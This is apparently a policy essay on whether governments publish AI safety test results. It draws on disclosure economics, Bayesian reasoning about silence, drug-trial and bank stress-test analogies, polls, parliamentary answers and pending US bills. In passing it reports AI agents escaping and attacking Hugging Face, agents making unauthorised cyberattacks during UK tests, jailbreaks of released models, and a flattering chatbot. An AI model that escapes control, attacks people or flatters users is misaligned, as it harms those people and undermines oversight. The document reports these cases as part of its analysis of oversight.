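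In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman hides only very unfavourable facts. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman found that even a monopolist whose customers will never return, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading them, discloses everything.

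These results hold only if the seller's statements are true and easy to make and check, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who has done research on ulcers. A patient might need years of medical training to understand the research. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that claim is hard to verify. AI test scores have a milder form of the same problem, because readers can't judge them without knowing how the tests were run.

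### When the seller may know nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who doesn't have a forecast, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

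A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors think there is a probability q that a manager knows the company's value. Managers who know it will disclose any value above some cut-off c and hide the rest. Investors will pay the average value of all the silent companies, informed and uninformed together. A manager exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so c must equal that average, which gives:

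c = 100 × [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q

If q is 50%, the cut-off is about 41, so silence lowers investors' estimate only from 50 to 41. If q is 90%, the cut-off is 24. As q approaches 100%, the cut-off falls to zero and Grossman's result holds again.

Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that as some investors become more likely to learn whether a company has received information, the cut-off for disclosure falls, so companies disclose more. That supports the case for a public register of government AI tests. If customers knew a test had taken place, a developer would find it harder to leave the result out of its system card without arousing suspicion.

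### Why a government tester is different

A seller's silence is suspicious because a seller with good news would profit from sharing it. Officials don't earn more by reporting that a model did well, and they may leave a clean result unpublished because writing it up takes time. Without a reward for disclosing good news, unravelling may never start.

Officials may also want to publish bad news to show that their work is needed, or to hide it to keep a developer's cooperation. Because these motives conflict, it would be a mistake to assume the worst about every model that a government has tested without publishing a report.

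Developers, however, sell the models being tested, and they usually learn what the government found. Grossman's reasoning suggests that a developer with a flattering result from CAISI would advertise it, so a card without one should make readers a little suspicious. But this inference depends on readers knowing that CAISI tested the model and that the developer was free to report the result. Readers knew neither when OpenAI left CAISI out of the GPT-5.6 card, so the omission was only weak evidence of a bad result.

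### How much silence should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a precise answer. It needs three numbers:

- p, the probability that a model has a serious problem, before considering what the testers have published;
- b, the probability that the testers publish their findings if the model has a serious problem;
- g, the probability that they publish their findings if it doesn't.

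If the testers publish nothing about the model, the probability of a serious problem becomes:

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The numerator is the chance that a model has a serious problem and the testers stay silent. The denominator is the chance that they stay silent whether or not it has one. Silence lowers the probability of a serious problem only if b, the chance that testers publish when there is one, is greater than g, the chance that they publish when there isn't. If b and g are equal, silence leaves the probability unchanged.

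The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody outside the testing bodies knows the real ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious problem, so p is 20%.

If a body publishes nothing, all 100 models get the same silence, and the probability stays at 20%.

A body that mainly issues warnings might publish 90% of its serious findings and 10% of its clean ones. It would report on 18 of the 20 bad models and 8 of the 80 good ones. That leaves 74 models without a report, 2 of them bad, so the probability that an unreported model is bad falls to 2.7%.

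A body that mainly publishes good news might release 20% of its serious findings and 80% of its clean ones. If it tested 100 models and 20 had serious problems, it would report on 4 of those 20 and 64 of the other 80, leaving 16 of each unreported. A model without a report would then have a 50% chance of a serious problem, compared with 20% for all tested models, so a reader would be wrong to take silence as reassurance.

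Now suppose that the body that issues warnings tests only half of the models, and outsiders can't tell which half. It reports on 9 of the 10 bad models it tests and 4 of the 40 good ones. That leaves 87 models without a report, including 50 that it never tested, and 11 of the 87 (12.6%) are bad. The lack of a report is still evidence that a model is good, but much weaker evidence than before.

| What the body does | b | g | Probability of a serious problem after silence |
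|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Mainly publishes warnings | 90% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Mainly publishes good news | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Mainly publishes warnings but tests only half the models | 45% | 5% | 12.6% |

Silence multiplies the odds of a serious problem by (1 − b)/(1 − g) whatever the value of p, so people who disagree about p can still agree on how much silence matters. For the body that issues warnings and tests every model, this factor is one-ninth. Someone who started at 50% should end at 10%, and someone who started at 5% should end at about 0.6%.

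The examples assume that the tests find every serious problem, which no AI tester claims. Suppose the body that issues warnings tests all 100 models but detects only 10 of the 20 bad ones. The other 10 pass, and the body publishes a clean report on about one of them. That leaves nine missed bad models without a report, plus one that was detected but not reported. Since 72 good models also have no report, the chance that a model without a report is bad is 12.2% instead of 2.7%. A published clean report would be only slightly more reassuring, because about one in nine would be wrong.

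The value of b also depends on the date and the subject. UK AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks weeks after OpenAI published its system card, so silence on launch day was weaker evidence of good results than silence a month later would have been. The institute has also reported on named models' hacking abilities far more readily than on their knowledge of biology, so its silence about biological weapons is less reassuring than its silence about hacking.

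Readers can also misjudge the risk by relying on an old publication policy. If the body that issues warnings stopped publishing, readers who didn't know would still put the risk for a model without a report at 2.7%, when it was really 20%. That is a good reason for a government to announce any halt. The White House did not announce CAISI's.

Unpublished tests can still be useful. If testers privately report all 20 problems and the developers repair half of them, only 10% of the models still have a serious problem at launch. Someone who knew about the testing and the repairs should be less worried, even if the testers never published anything. But that reassurance comes from knowing about the repairs, and the testers' silence doesn't add to it.

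Since the start of 2025, CAISI has published almost none of its results on American models, whether serious or clean. UK AISI's publication rates are harder to estimate. It has published several unflattering findings and some results that a developer might welcome, but comparing the rates for serious and clean results would require knowing how many of each it didn't publish.

### How people read silence in practice

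Experiments suggest that many people are less suspicious of silence than a careful reader would be in theory, even in the simple case where the sender has something to gain.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, a sender with anything above 1 should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

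Senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. How much they hid was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so they had apparently misjudged the silence rather than answered carelessly.

This happened when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People reading about AI tests are usually in the same position. They seldom find out what an unpublished result was, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. An article about these experiments on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

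The game leaves out the hardest part of interpreting a government's silence. Its receivers knew that the sender had a number and wanted them to guess high. People reading about AI tests often don't know whether a test took place or what the officials want. They could therefore be too trusting, as the receivers were, or too suspicious.

Films provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they refuse. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics, and these were mostly bad. Their average critics' score was 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

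If audiences had understood this, withholding a film from critics would not have benefited the studio. *To Review or Not to Review?*, an earlier paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), found that withholding was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the US box office. The later study also matched withheld films with similar ones that critics had seen, and found a revenue difference of about 35% to 55%. Viewers rated the withheld films about half a point lower out of ten than films of comparable quality, seemingly because they had expected something better.

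The revenue gap was also smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had appeared. That fits the idea that withholding works by keeping people uninformed.

Withholding may not have caused the extra revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold and may pick those that will sell well without reviews. Brown and colleagues considered whether unusually good trailers could explain the pattern, but withheld films with bigger marketing budgets did worse than that explanation predicts. The effect also comes mainly from 2006 to 2009, and was small and statistically insignificant in the earlier years.

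The share of films that studios withheld rose from about 6% in the first period to 18% in the second. Brown and colleagues suggested that studios had learned that audiences don't punish silence, though they allowed for other explanations. A developer could learn the same lesson if it never lost customers by leaving government results out of a system card.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that many filmgoers probably didn't know a studio had withheld the film from critics. These filmgoers may have been good at interpreting silence but failed to notice it. The same could easily happen with AI tests, since few customers know which reports to expect. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A government tester doesn't profit from a model's sales the way a studio profits from tickets. Critics review a withheld film within days of its release, but an unpublished fault in an AI model may stay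 unknown for years.

### Antidepressants

In a rare case from medicine, outsiders could later count the trials that had gone unpublished. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they intend to use in an application for approval, and then report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The researchers got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the other four from the FDA's website.

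The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals had published 37 of the positive trials. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had not appeared, 11 had appeared in a form that suggested success, and 3 had appeared as unsuccessful. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

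If an unsuccessful trial counts as a serious problem in the formula, p was 36 out of 74, or 49%. The chance of publication was 39% for an unsuccessful trial (b) and 97% for a successful one (g). Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were unsuccessful, so the probability that a trial had been unsuccessful, given silence, was 96%. The journals favored good news even more strongly than the imaginary body that mainly publishes good news.

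The formula still understates the harm because it counts any publication as informative. The 11 trials that were published as successes misled readers more directly than silence would have. Government AI reports could mislead readers in the same way if they highlighted the better results and left out the worse ones.

Reporting later improved. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. In the meantime, leading journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues credited these changes with a major role in the improvement, but noted that lawsuits and publicity might have brought it about anyway.

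The comparison with AI tests is useful but imperfect. Drug companies and journals were responsible for the gaps in the medical literature, while the government held the fuller record. With AI tests, the government itself often holds the unpublished results and decides whether to release them. The FDA also judged each trial against an outcome fixed in advance, which made it possible to count the failures. AI testers have no agreed pass mark, so even someone with access to all of CAISI's files might struggle to decide which results were "serious". And a drug company can't sell its product without the FDA's approval, whereas an AI developer can decline a voluntary test.

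A regulator's files can be incomplete too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on a FOIA request for everything the FDA could release on the trials of six antidepressants. The files lacked a key measure of patients' improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the data for four of these on a drug company's website. The gap may have had an innocent cause, but a government release can evidently be lopsided even when the agency has no product to sell.

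### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, a central bank or other supervisor estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. These tests are closer to AI testing in one respect, because the government produces the result and decides whether to publish it.

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) concludes that disclosure is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, though it can make individual banks less efficient. The main argument for publication is market discipline, meaning that investors can demand better terms from a risky bank or avoid it. But bankers may make worse decisions in order to look good in the test, and investors may overreact to bad news. Traders may also do less of their own research on banks, which deprives supervisors of a useful source of information.

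Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* reports a recommendation that supervisors keep their test models secret so that banks can't "study to the test", but publish detailed information about each bank's risks so that the market can judge whether a bank has gamed the test. AI testers can similarly keep their questions secret and publish the scores.

One harm from publishing bad test results is much greater for banks than for AI developers. If a bad result frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, a sound bank can fail. A bad report on an AI model doesn't create the fault it describes, although it may attract people who want to exploit it. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, so they depend less than AI testers do on the goodwill of the companies they test.

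In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from tests of how they might fare in the Covid-19 pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would make the whole programme less credible, because disclosure was the main point of the tests. They could object before the results came out because the Federal Reserve had announced its plan and the release date. AI testers have no such timetable, so few people notice when a report on a model is not published.

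## Do the public and legislators take silence as reassurance?

No study appears to have measured how people react when a government tests an AI model and publishes nothing, so nobody knows whether that silence reassures the public. There is more evidence, though also indirect, for the separate claim that the words "tested by the government" reassure people even without a result. British ministers use the words to reassure Parliament, and some members accept them while others don't. In the United States, the halt of June 2026 worried legislators in both parties, but the reports they mainly missed were those on Chinese models.

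### How many people know about the testers?

People can draw conclusions from a testing body's silence only if they know the body exists. *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), by the Australian charity Minderoo, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute. That institute was new, and UK AISI may be much better known in Britain. But recognition would have to be several times higher than 9% before most of the public could notice a missing report.

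The American evidence supports the same conclusion. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) on 18 and 19 June, nine days after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. When asked if they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The question seems to refer to the government's dispute with Anthropic, whose Mythos and Fable models had gone offline less than a week earlier. If more than half of Americans had no view on that dispute, very few were probably following CAISI's publications.

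Most people never notice when a government says nothing about a test, so the silence probably neither reassures nor worries them. In laboratory games, people trusted silence too much, but every player knew that someone was holding back a number.

### Does government testing make people feel safer?

Surveys show that Americans like the idea of government testing. AIPI, a think tank that favours stricter AI policy, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 59% supported government safety tests of AI models and 23% opposed them. Given a choice, 65% wanted to require companies to submit their most advanced models for review, and 22% preferred a voluntary system like the present one.

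Voters who support testing may not feel safer once a model has been tested. Some may want tests because they think the models are dangerous, and 56% of the same voters were more concerned than excited about AI. AIPI told them that the tests would cover risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but not that the government might keep the results to itself, so the poll can't show how they would feel about a test with no published result. Pollsters also don't seem to have asked what people think governments check, or whether they believe a tested model has passed.

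When asked by Verasight, 89% of respondents supported making AI companies disclose the safety-test results for their most powerful systems, with almost no difference between the parties. This is some evidence that a statement without results wouldn't satisfy the public, but it is weaker than it looks because the question was about companies, not governments. The answers for and against also add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option, and some of the 89% may hardly have thought about the issue before.

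How much an official test reassures people probably depends on how much they trust the officials. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively (reported in The Next Web, 2026), and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found in September that fewer than half of American adults trusted information from government agencies.

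Trust also varies with party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In Verasight's survey, Republicans were the group most likely to side with the government on whether a model was safe; 38% did so, and 9% sided with Anthropic. The same official statement might therefore reassure different parties' voters under different presidents.

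The surveys seem to conflict on whether Americans trust the government more than AI companies. Among Verasight's respondents who had an opinion, about twice as many preferred the government. But Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. Both results can be right, since someone may dislike the government's own use of AI and still not want a company to judge the safety of its own product. In 2025, Gallup found that majorities favoured testing by independent experts, which would avoid having to choose between the government and the companies.

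American results may not apply elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. So an announcement from Singapore's institute might reassure Singaporeans more than the same announcement from the US testing body would reassure Americans.

Research on labels comes closer to showing the effect of a bare statement that a system was tested. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the two biggest sources of trust in AI systems seemed to be responsible authorities and personal experience. One interviewee said that trust arises because a system is "approved by professionals". This suggests that an official test could reassure people who never see the score.

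An experiment with 2,610 people gives some reason for doubt. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label on a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic label, which disclosed only that the system was AI, made no detectable difference. Labels that warned about the flattery or its effects lowered trust by a small amount (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and did little to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice. A short notice about government testing might have as little effect as the basic label. But the basic label didn't mention a check by any authority, which the interviews suggest is what people respond to.

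The researcher Mökander, quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, argued that most Britons don't need or want to know how language models work, but do want reassurance. If that is right, many people would find "the government has tested it" more useful than a page of scores, and it would also be easy to mislead them with that statement.

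At least one professional publication has overstated the purpose of the testing. In August 2026, a photo caption in Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said that UK AISI tests models "to make sure they are safe to be put into public use". The institute has never claimed to do that. The article itself was about AI agents that had attacked real people during one of the institute's tests. A single caption is weak evidence about the public, but Out-Law News' readers are mostly lawyers and their clients, who might be expected to care about the difference between testing a model and clearing it for release.

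### What ministers tell Parliament

British ministers regularly cite UK AISI's testing when members ask about the risks of AI, but they seldom give a result. In a recent example, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the Foreign Secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. Reed did not ask about testing, but on 3 December the minister Chris Elmore replied, among other things, that UK AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

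Direct questions about a named model have not produced more information. Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) reproduces a question about what information the government held on UK AISI's assessment of Grok. Narayan answered on 5 March that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The MP could not tell from this whether UK AISI had assessed Grok or, if it had, how well Grok had done.

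Other answers from the same period are similar:

| Date | Subject of the question | Minister's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Making pre-deployment tests compulsory | UK AISI has tested over 30 models | Narayan |
| 24 November 2025 | Robust testing before deployment | The government has partnerships with developers "to ensure the safety of the models they develop" | Lloyd |
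| 14 January 2026 | Access to the latest models from four developers | No "running commentary", but UK AISI aims to publish results where possible | Narayan |
| 28 April 2026 | AI safety | Over 30 models tested, and findings change models before deployment, "reducing the risk from day one" | Narayan |
| 16 June 2026 | National security | UK AISI had Mythos and Fable before release | Westminster Brief |
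| 16 July 2026 | AI legislation | UK AISI gives the government "the best understanding of model capabilities" | Westminster Brief |

Some of these answers go further than the testers' own statements. UK AISI's leaders wrote that they never endorse the safety of a model, but Lloyd told the Lords that the government's partnerships exist to ensure that models are safe. The phrase "reducing the risk from day one" is easier to defend, because UK AISI has found flaws that developers then repaired. But it doesn't indicate how much risk remained, which a member would need to know when deciding whether to support a new law.

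In the Lords debate of 16 June, members reacted differently to the same assurance. One peer described UK AISI as among the leading bodies in the world and asked only whether it could work closely with its American counterparts. Another pointed out that before Fable and Mythos were launched, the institute had found ways around their safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. That peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The minister repeated that UK AISI had tested both models and described the government's advice to companies.

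A third peer asked whether Anthropic was dealing with the jailbreak that had worried the Americans. The minister replied that UK AISI gives feedback to developers and "publishes its findings so that others can see them as well", but did not say whether anyone had fixed the fault.

The second peer could challenge the minister because some of UK AISI's findings were public, probably through Anthropic's system cards. Without those findings, the peer would have had little with which to answer the statement that experts had tested the models. On its own, that statement may therefore reassure people most when they know nothing about the results.

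In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025), another MP, who had put written questions to the government about AI companies, did not fully accept its view that the companies were keeping to international agreements. The MP asked for compulsory evaluations before release and more transparency from companies.

Committee chairs pressed the government harder in September 2026. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah asked how confident the government was that developers' own safety evaluations before release were robust enough. She wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, so she was responding to a known incident rather than a missing report.

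Three days later, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to UK AISI's director that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not test results, but it clearly wanted more from the institute than assurances passed on by ministers.

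Narayan has also been more cautious outside Parliament. He said in September that testing was not enough and that the risks had grown (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

None of this shows whether silence itself reassures legislators. The parliamentary record doesn't explain why members didn't ask a question. If no MP asks about a particular model, they may assume it is safe, but they may equally be unaware of it or busy with something else.

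### The Budd and Khanna letters

After the American halt became public, at least two members of Congress objected in writing. Neither took the silence as reassurance or as a sign that an American model was dangerous, and their complaints were narrower than the press coverage might suggest.

Budd, a Republican, wrote on 26 June to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves officials plenty of room to withhold information. Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd was blunter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

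Budd singled out the results on DeepSeek because they helped researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", and he saw open research as a way to keep America ahead. He did not mention that CAISI had published no report on an American model since 2024. Three weeks after his letter, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, though nothing shows that the letter prompted it.

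Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked four questions and wanted answers by 1 September:

- What justified the removal of CAISI's two leaders, the deletion of documents about its testing agreements and the block on its reports?
- How would the department respond to the security problems with Kimi K3, and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
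- How would it measure and reduce the risks from advanced Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda, disinformation and censorship?

Only the first question concerns the halt. Khanna wanted the missing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He argued that without them the government couldn't properly assess the models' ability to manipulate what people read.

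Khanna's second question also shows how published results let legislators ask specific questions. He quoted the finding by CAISI and UK AISI that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, and asked the department what it planned to do. He could not have drawn such a specific question about an American model from CAISI's reports, because CAISI had published none on American models. He could only ask for a reason for the halt itself.

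The two letters show that the concern crossed party lines, and that legislators with a strong interest in China noticed when they thought they might lose a source of information about the country. They are not enough to show that Congress in general was alarmed. The halt also coincided with a new executive order and the sudden removal of Anthropic's models, so some of the concern may have been about how the administration was handling AI as a whole.

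### Objections to the secret framework

Most of the other protests concerned the rules for early government access, not the test results. Semafor reported that the groups from the left and right that asked President Trump on 9 September for the framework's text warned that a lack of accountability would "likely lead to a loss of public trust". This contradicts the idea that secrecy keeps people calm, but it was a forecast, and it came from campaign groups and similar organisations, not legislators.

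The sworn statements in Protect Democracy's lawsuit describe practical harm. Becker (2026) explained in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* that California's legislature was about to vote on its own voluntary scheme for checking AI models. Its members needed to know whether to copy, add to or depart from the federal rules, which none of them could read. They also feared the federal government would claim its policy overrode state law.

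Becker represents part of Silicon Valley, and his constituents wanted to know whether the government could again force a company to shut off its models at 90 minutes' notice. He testified that he could not fully answer them. He also contrasted the secrecy with how California had written its bill. Consumer groups had objected to a liability clause, the legislature had removed it in public, and the groups had dropped their opposition.

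Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site whose readers include congressional staff. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he testified that reporters could not check officials' statements against the framework's text or tell readers which companies were taking part. They had to rely on anonymous sources, who might be breaking a confidence by talking. Hendrix also wanted to investigate whether the government had favoured insiders, but stressed that he was not alleging it had. The site had covered classified programmes before, but never unclassified rules whose details a few companies knew and the public couldn't see.

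One of the articles Hendrix cited does concern test results. On 17 June, Merve Hickok predicted in Tech Policy Press that participating companies would presumably learn their own models' scores, "while the public will be kept in the dark". She added that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not know the scores either.

Becker and Hendrix both made their statements under oath and declared that no party to the case had paid them. But Protect Democracy filed the statements to show that the secrecy was doing harm, so they aren't evidence of how common that harm is. Protect Democracy also argued that investors, businesses and independent evaluators were making decisions without information they needed. None of this shows that anyone mistook an unpublished test result for a good one, and Becker and Hendrix knew what information was missing and wanted it.

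### A sudden halt compared with a quiet gap

People probably react differently to a halt they know about than to results that never appear. The press reported CAISI's halt on 9 June, and Budd objected within 17 days. By then, CAISI had gone almost 18 months without publishing a report on an American model, but neither his letter nor Khanna's mentions that.

The British record is similar. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute acknowledged, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that it had so far shared its results primarily "within government channels and with AI companies". Members of Parliament had asked about testing during that time, but the 11 months without a report on a named model seem to have caused no outcry. The government said in its factsheet on the Trends Report that sharing evidence from tests was a way to build trust.

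By contrast, the press noticed within days when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Semafor described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Likewise, in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, parliamentarians could compare what Google had published with a specific promise it had made.

Visible gaps in a document can have the same effect. In late November 2026, Byrne asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in a report by METR on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 4 December, White (2026) refused to supply the missing parts in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This was not a government test, but Byrne could ask about the missing passages because METR had published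 the rest.

In each of these cases, people had something to compare the silence with, such as an earlier report, a promise or a blacked-out paragraph. Unlike a report that a testing body never announced, a halt also has a date and someone to blame, so a senator knows whom to write to.

The comparison rests on a handful of cases, and those that caused controversy are the easiest to find. They also involved important models and came when politicians were paying much more attention to AI than in 2025. An unannounced gap in reporting might attract more notice now. Still, the difference is large enough that an official who wants to avoid questions is safer letting reports lapse than ordering a halt. CAISI's reports on American models had lapsed long before anyone reportedly ordered one.

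## Would any law make the results public?

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to require a government body to publish what it finds when it tests an AI model. The main American bills of summer 2026 would not change that. California already requires large developers to publish some test results, but its law does not apply to federal testers.

A law can require testing without making the results public. Suppose a law makes OpenAI give each new model to the NSA before release, and makes the NSA send its findings to the Commerce Secretary. That law creates a duty to test and a duty to report to government, but OpenAI's customers would learn the results only if someone also had a duty to publish them.

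Any federal bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the bill that deals most directly with CAISI's own reports. It was introduced on 18 June, nine days after the press reported the halt on publication. The House science committee approved it a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House does not seem to have voted on it.

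The bill would write the testing body into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it. The text offered to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), includes a paragraph headed "Optional publication". Under it, the director "may" release certain evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate, but would not have to publish anything.

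Even this permission may not cover every test. It applies to a paragraph on evaluating American and foreign systems and looking for security flaws, but doesn't mention the separate paragraph on voluntary agreements with developers. A test of an unreleased American model could fall under both paragraphs, but a cautious government lawyer might advise against publishing the results.

The bill would exempt from FOIA anything a developer gives the director to carry out this work. That is broader than FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers only confidential business information. The director could not make the material public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

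Suppose OpenAI lends the center a model without safeguards and tells it about a fault that OpenAI hasn't yet repaired. The center then finds that the model can break into a company's network. The director would need OpenAI's consent to disclose the fault. The director could probably publish the center's finding, but the bill, like Exemption 4, doesn't settle whether a test result counts as the developer's information.

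The express permission might still reassure a nervous official, because the Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise. Transformer also argues that writing CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence. The bill may protect the center's existence and budget in this way, but it gives its publications little protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the text would stop the director from agreeing to another pause. The annual report to Congress would cover the center's budget, goals, staffing gaps and international competition, but it would not have to include the results for any particular model.

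### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act was a much larger discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and put it in charge of licensing private auditors.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists evaluating AI systems among CAISI's tasks, but no duty to publish the evaluations. Developers would publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, while auditors would report to CAISI. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the audits.

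For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. Transformer reported in July that this provision had "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress. Nobody had introduced the draft by then, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

One of those parts was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Of the summer's bills, it has the strongest rules on publication. It is aimed at catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out this process for the very largest developers:

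- At least every six months, a licensed private organisation assesses how well the developer is controlling these risks. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
- Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
- The developer may redact only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets and national security, and must describe and justify the cuts.
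- Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction as too broad. A senior Commerce official then has 30 days to review it.

A developer that failed to publish could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Because reports would be due on a fixed schedule, outsiders could also notice if one was missing.

The July text has a serious gap, however. If the assessor later decides that its favourable verdict no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, but only to the department and the developer. The duty to publish covers the regular reports and does not mention supplemental ones. If the assessor changed its verdict just after a regular report, the public might not learn of it from the regular reports for about seven months.

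The bill would also exempt from FOIA the assessment reports held by the government, so a journalist who thought a company had cut too much would have to persuade an official to challenge the redactions. Because the published reports would come from private assessors, CAISI could still withhold its own results.

### Compulsory tests

Other bills would make developers submit to government testing. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the files needed to run it. Fines would start at $100,000 a day.

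The bill doesn't require the NSA to publish its findings. The agency would use them to write guidance that helps companies fix problems voluntarily. Outside researchers could also use the NSA's test facility, and the agency could restrict what they publish only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. Some results might become public this way, although a company could call a great deal proprietary. The bill would also set up a registry where developers could attest that they had submitted a model for testing, but it does not specify whether the public could see the entries.

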